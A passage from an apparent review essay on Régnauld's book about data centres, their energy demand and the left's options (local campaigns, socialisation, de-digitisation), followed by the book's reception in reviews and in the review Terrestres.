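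Régnauld compares data centres with the *mégabassines*, huge irrigation reservoirs that the environmental movement Les Soulèvements de la Terre has fought on the ground. A crowd can occupy a reservoir because it is in one place. Digital infrastructure also takes up land, but its sites are often scattered, and if people blocked one, the service would probably keep running from another. The group Le nuage était sous nos pieds ("The cloud was beneath our feet") counted about fifteen local campaigns against data centres in December 2025. Régnauld welcomes these campaigns but thinks they will not be enough unless someone also challenges the choices that make data centres necessary.

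Local government might not challenge them either. Régnauld gives the example of Bordeaux, where a Green city hall supported an enormous data centre project in January 2026. He sees this as fatalism, a feeling that one must go along with the times. But the council that supported the project is exactly the kind of body he wants to involve. He could answer that the city never held a real debate about needs. Still, a debate may end the same way, and a town that refuses can expect the company to ask a neighbouring town.

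Socialisation would deal with the problem at a higher level, but the first part of the book complicates the third. If the French state is already hardening, it is a risky owner for the country's data centres. Régnauld sees this danger, so he insists on democratic control and rules out authoritarian bodies. He would need a form of public ownership that a future authoritarian government could not simply take over, and he doesn't describe one in the introduction. France would also own only the buildings and machines. As he notes, most of the AI systems that run in them come from the United States.

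That leaves de-digitisation, the one measure that acts directly on demand. To hold European consumption at its 2023 level, people would have to do without roughly 190 to 270 TWh a year by 2035. Régnauld sets no target in the introduction and doesn't say which activities should go first. Reopening town hall counters would have its merits but would hardly save that much electricity. The large savings would have to come from uses of AI that many people like.

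### Reviews, interviews and the reply in *Terrestres*

Régnauld promoted the book widely in its first month. Two days after publication, he spoke at the Fête de l'Humanité, a large left-wing festival, and his publisher then announced events in Toulouse, Rennes and Lille. On her podcast, Saliou treated the book as a guide to who's who in the technology debate before the 2027 presidential election. Régnauld says recent elections have pushed the left to work out what it should do about technology.

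Guillaud reviews the book warmly. He thinks Régnauld rejects the simplifications of both right and left, and so gets past the sense of powerlessness they produce. In his headings Guillaud sets "protech" against "antitech", and he labels the critics of technology "moralist drift". This makes the book seem to treat the two sides more equally than Régnauld intends. Régnauld regards French technofascism as a danger to democracy, and his fellow critics as allies who make mistakes.

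Some of those allies doubt that anyone can take control of technology in the way he hopes. In October 2026 the review *Terrestres* published an extract from a "survival manual" by an anonymous collective, the Comité invisible. In *Torpiller les dépendances technologiques, inventer de nouvelles techniques*, the Comité invisible (2026) argues that the idea of reappropriating technology to change its uses is misleading. As the title indicates, the collective would rather sink technological dependencies and invent new techniques. The argument only partly applies to Régnauld, because he agrees with Ouellet that a change of owner or use is not enough. He and the collective differ more over institutions, which he wants to work through.

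Thirteen days later, *Terrestres* published the direct reply to his book. Allier and Lapière-Bourrély, both historians, answer his "internal critique" by returning to the foundations of technocritique and stressing the materiality of technologies, meaning the physical things they are made of and need. Régnauld also writes about mines, water, electronic waste and the workers who assemble the machines and label the data, and says that today's systems still depend on the "forced labour of nature".

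The disagreement is probably about how much follows from technology's materiality. If a data centre needs the same mines and power stations whoever runs it, then voters can decide democratically how many to build but can't make any of them harmless, which strengthens the case for refusing them. Régnauld can reply that somebody still has to decide which ones to refuse, and that hospitals and benefit offices already depend on some of them. On that view, materiality is a reason to reduce, the first of his two requirements, but doesn't determine how far to go.
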